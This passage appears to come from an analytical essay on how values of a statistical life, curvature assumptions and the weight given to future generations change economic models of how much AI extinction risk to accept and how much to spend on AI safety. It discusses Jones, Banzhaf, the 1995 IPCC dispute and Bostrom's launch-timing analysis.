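Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, so economists use data on many workers to estimate how pay rises with risk among people who are alike in occupation, region and union membership. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, credits this method with using real decisions about money. But the people who die from air pollution tend to be older and less healthy than the workers in these studies, and people may dread some deaths more than others. Surveys can cover any kind of risk, though what people say they would pay doesn't always match what they do.

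The estimates vary widely. Banzhaf compared several syntheses of the American research and found average values from $4.3 million to $13.8 million. One synthesis gave $3.7 million or $6.5 million, depending on which of two federal agencies' records of workplace deaths the researchers used. Banzhaf weighted and combined the syntheses to get $8.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

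Banzhaf admits that his weights are subjective, and he published his code so that others could change them. But the weights reflect judgments about which studies to trust, so people with opposite moral views could agree on them. The value of a statistical life seems to pass the test for a purely technical parameter when it is used as a measure of the extra pay American workers accept for small risks.

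The uncertainty still matters a great deal. The table applies Jones's rule to three values of v, with 10% growth and a hazard rate of 1%.

| Value of a statistical life | v | Years of AI use, γ = 1 | Chance of extinction, γ = 1 | Years of AI use, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 million | 3 | 70 | 50% | 10 |
| $9.6 million | 6 | 40 | 33% | 4.5 |
| $14.4 million | 9 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Even the choice of consumption figure affects the result. Jones used $40,000 a person in 2023 and $56,000 in a 2025 paper. With the second figure, the same $10 million gives a v of about 4.5, and the logarithmic planner runs the AI for 55 years instead of 40.

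### From one worker's risk to everyone's

Banzhaf treats a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as typical of the jobs in wage studies. Jones's hazard rate of 1% is a hundred times higher. Wage studies show how people respond to small risks, and the modeller has to choose a value of γ to extrapolate to larger ones.

For example, a person with a v of 6 would accept a one-time 1-in-10,000 risk of death in return for a permanent rise in consumption of about 0.06%, whichever curve the modeller uses. All three curves fit the wage data equally well, but they give very different answers for a 10% risk. Consumption would have to nearly double with γ = 1 and triple with γ = 2, and with γ = 3 no increase would be enough.

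How people feel about large risks is still a factual question that surveys could study. But a roofer's extra pay for dangerous work includes nothing for the loss of his children and his town, because they would survive his death. Jones's planner values extinction by adding up the deaths. In its summary of his 2023 lecture, Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, connects this with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being.

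Suppose a reader accepts every wage study but thinks the end of humanity is twice as bad as the deaths that make it up. To express this in Jones's rule, she has to enter 12 instead of 6 for the utility of life, and with 10% growth and a 1% hazard she would never switch the AI on. Her view is consistent with the wage data. The number may be technical as a measure of workers' choices, but using it to measure how bad extinction is involves a value judgement. A modeller can avoid making that judgement by reporting the risk and the lost benefits separately, as Gan does.

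### The dispute over unequal lives

The workers in these studies are also mostly from rich countries. Poorer people will pay less to avoid a given risk, so the value of a statistical life is lower where incomes are lower. In 1995 this caused a diplomatic quarrel at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments.

A group of economists including David Pearce of University College London drafted a chapter comparing the damage from global warming with the cost of preventing it. According to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995), they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru objected at a meeting in Geneva that July, saying the work "contained errors".

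Pearce called the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He told Times Higher Education that the chapter "simply says that people value risks differently", and that income affects how they value them. He warned that assessing everyone equally would lead countries to spend their whole national income on saving lives.

Pearce was right that people in poor countries offer less money for safety. But the economists were going to add these values together, and so use them to weigh lives against each other. If an American life enters the sum at $1.5 million and an Indian one at $100,000, a policy that saves 14 Indians but kills one American counts as a loss. Poorer people's smaller offers don't show that their lives matter less, because they have less money to offer. An economist could accept all of Pearce's data and still refuse to add the values this way.

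The IPCC changed its summary for policymakers but left the disputed passage in the chapter. In its 2001 report, a section called *The Use of Average Damages* discussed the alternative of calculating an average value and applying it to everybody. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says that the panel had recommended uniform values.

Jones's model can show that uniform values aren't neutral either. He puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries, which makes consumption in those countries about $800 a year. With logarithmic utility, v is then about 2.1 instead of 6. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth everywhere, with an extinction hazard rate of 2% a year. An American planner would not run it, but a planner who considered only the preferences of people consuming $800 a year would run it for 29 years and accept a 44% chance of extinction.

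Extinction would kill both groups, so a planner has to override the wishes of one, and wage studies can't show whose wishes should count for more.

### The constant ū and lives worse than death

Jones sets the utility of death at zero and calls this a free normalization. By itself it is harmless, because adding 100 to the utility of every outcome, including death, would not change the planner's choices. The gap in utility between being alive and being dead does affect those choices, and it depends on ū, the constant in the utility function. Once death is at zero, a life is better than death if its utility is positive and worse if it is negative.

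Jones has no other constant to adjust, so fitting ū to a v of 6 today also fixes the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Setting v to zero in his formula, with today's consumption as 1, gives that level:

- γ = 1: 6 + log c = 0, so c = e^(−6), or about 0.0025
- γ = 2: 7c − 1 = 0, so c = 1/7, or about 0.14
- γ = 3: 6.5c² − 0.5 = 0, so c = 1/√13, or about 0.28

Multiplying by $40,000 turns these into dollars. The last column assumes that American consumption has grown by 2% a year.

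| Curvature γ | ū | Life is worse than death below | When the average American passed this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $99 a year | Before 1870 |
| 2 | 7 | $5,700 a year | 1920s |
| 3 | 6.5 | $11,100 a year | About 1960 |

Jones doesn't give these dollar figures, but they follow from his formula. With γ = 2, an average life in the least developed countries, at $800 a year, is far below the line. Jones adds that most people in history lived on not much less than that, so the curve implies that most of them would have been better off dead. A planner who used this curve for a society living on $800 would treat the risk of extinction as an advantage, and would run a dangerous AI even if it brought no growth.

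Jones could reply that his planner starts at $40,000 and only gets richer, so the lower part of the curve never affects the results. This is a good defence of his table, but not of applying the model to the whole world. Jones himself uses the curves to discuss how low-income Americans and people in the poorest countries would feel about the gamble.

With γ = 2, the curve implies that life on $800 a year is not worth living. People at that income go to great trouble to stay alive, so the evidence of their behavior shows that the curve is wrong about what they want. A reader can also object on ethical grounds that such lives are worth living, whatever anyone's spending suggests. If she keeps v = 6 and Jones's family of curves, she has to choose a γ of about 1.2 or less.

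But with γ at 1.2, Jones's planner would accept a 38% risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. The one-in-five limit discussed earlier requires a γ of at least 1.42, and at that value life is worse than death below about $2,000 a year. So nobody can hold both views and keep the rest of the model. Raising v could reconcile them, but with γ = 2 it would have to rise to 49, which makes a year of life worth almost $2 million, about eight times Jones's figure. The alternative is a different kind of curve, where the threshold below which life is worse than death doesn't depend on v.

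Evidence on income creates a further difficulty. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed estimates from around the world and found that when income is 10% higher, the value of a statistical life is only about 5% or 6% higher. In Jones's formula, the same increase in income raises it by 12% with γ = 1, by 23% with γ = 2 and by 35% with γ = 3. A γ of about 0.4 would match the evidence, but Jones avoids setting γ at 1 or below because he finds the implications unappealing.

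Some American agencies assume instead that the value of life rises in proportion to income. This corresponds to γ = 0.83, which keeps v at 6 however rich people become. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the planner would then never turn the AI off, and humanity would almost certainly die out eventually. This evidence doesn't refute Jones's curves, because comparisons between richer and poorer people may be a bad guide to what happens when everyone gets richer together. But Jones takes v from wage studies and rejects some values of γ on other grounds. Using the same kind of evidence for both would make the planner behave very differently.

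### How much to spend on safety

The value of life has an even more direct effect in the work the Australian minister cited. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he notes that few people think 4% was ideal.

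In the model, extinction has a 1% probability of happening at the end of a ten-year period if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and the first dollars reduce it the most. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Jones sets γ at 2 and values the rest of an average person's life at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

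| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Halving the value of life has the same effect as halving the risk, because the model multiplies the two. Someone who sees only the 8.3% can't tell whether the modeller thinks AI is safer or values life less.

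Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges he considered plausible. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it, and 65% gave at least 1%. He drew the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. This is a reasonable way to handle errors in measuring wages, but the range leaves out the $30 million value implied by the view that extinction is three times as bad as the deaths involved.

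Jones calls his baseline "entirely selfish" because it gives future generations no weight. He treats it as a cautious starting point, since anyone who thinks future lives are good will want to spend more. This is a good argument for spending at least something, so it supports the minister's point. People who disagree about future generations can often accept the same minimum. But giving future generations zero weight is still an ethical choice, and a government that took 15.8% as the right amount would spend about half as much as one that counted a single extra generation. Someone who expected future lives to be mostly miserable might not accept even the minimum.

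### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also leaves out future generations but reaches a much less cautious result. He asks when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and measures the outcome in years of life instead of money. He openly adopts a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count, and leaves the alternative for later work.

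Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a successful AI cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch with a risk x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. He compares the launch to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

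The result depends heavily on what the calculation counts. The first two rows below are Bostrom's. The others extend his formula, and the third row discounts future years at a 3% rate. The last two rows add the lives of future people, assuming that AI affects those lives only if it causes extinction. Over the next 10,000 years, a population of today's size would live a total of about 10,000 years for each person now alive.

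| What the calculation counts | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Existing people, who gain 1,360 years each | 97% |
| Existing people, who gain only 20 years each | 33% |
| Existing people, who gain 1,360 years each but discount later years by 3% | 44% |
| Existing people, plus 10,000 years of future lives for each of them | 12% |
| Existing people, plus 100,000 years of future lives for each of them | 1.3% |

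If AI also lengthened the lives of future people, the last two figures would be higher. How long AI would let people live is a factual question, but whether to count people who don't exist yet is a value judgment, and that choice alone can lower the limit from 97% to about 1%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. In most of his cases the best delay is a few years at most. He suggests developing the necessary technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it, when safety research would be most productive.

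Even people who care only about themselves would choose different launch dates. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore tends to bring the date forward. The belief that a life is complete at about 70 would push the date back, because the young would be risking years they still need and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects that belief, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness.

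In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* among recent arguments for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In reply to comments on the paper's forum version, he says that the view that only existing people matter may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that he studies it separately to make the problem manageable. He also accepts that people want things his calculation leaves out, such as for the world not to end.
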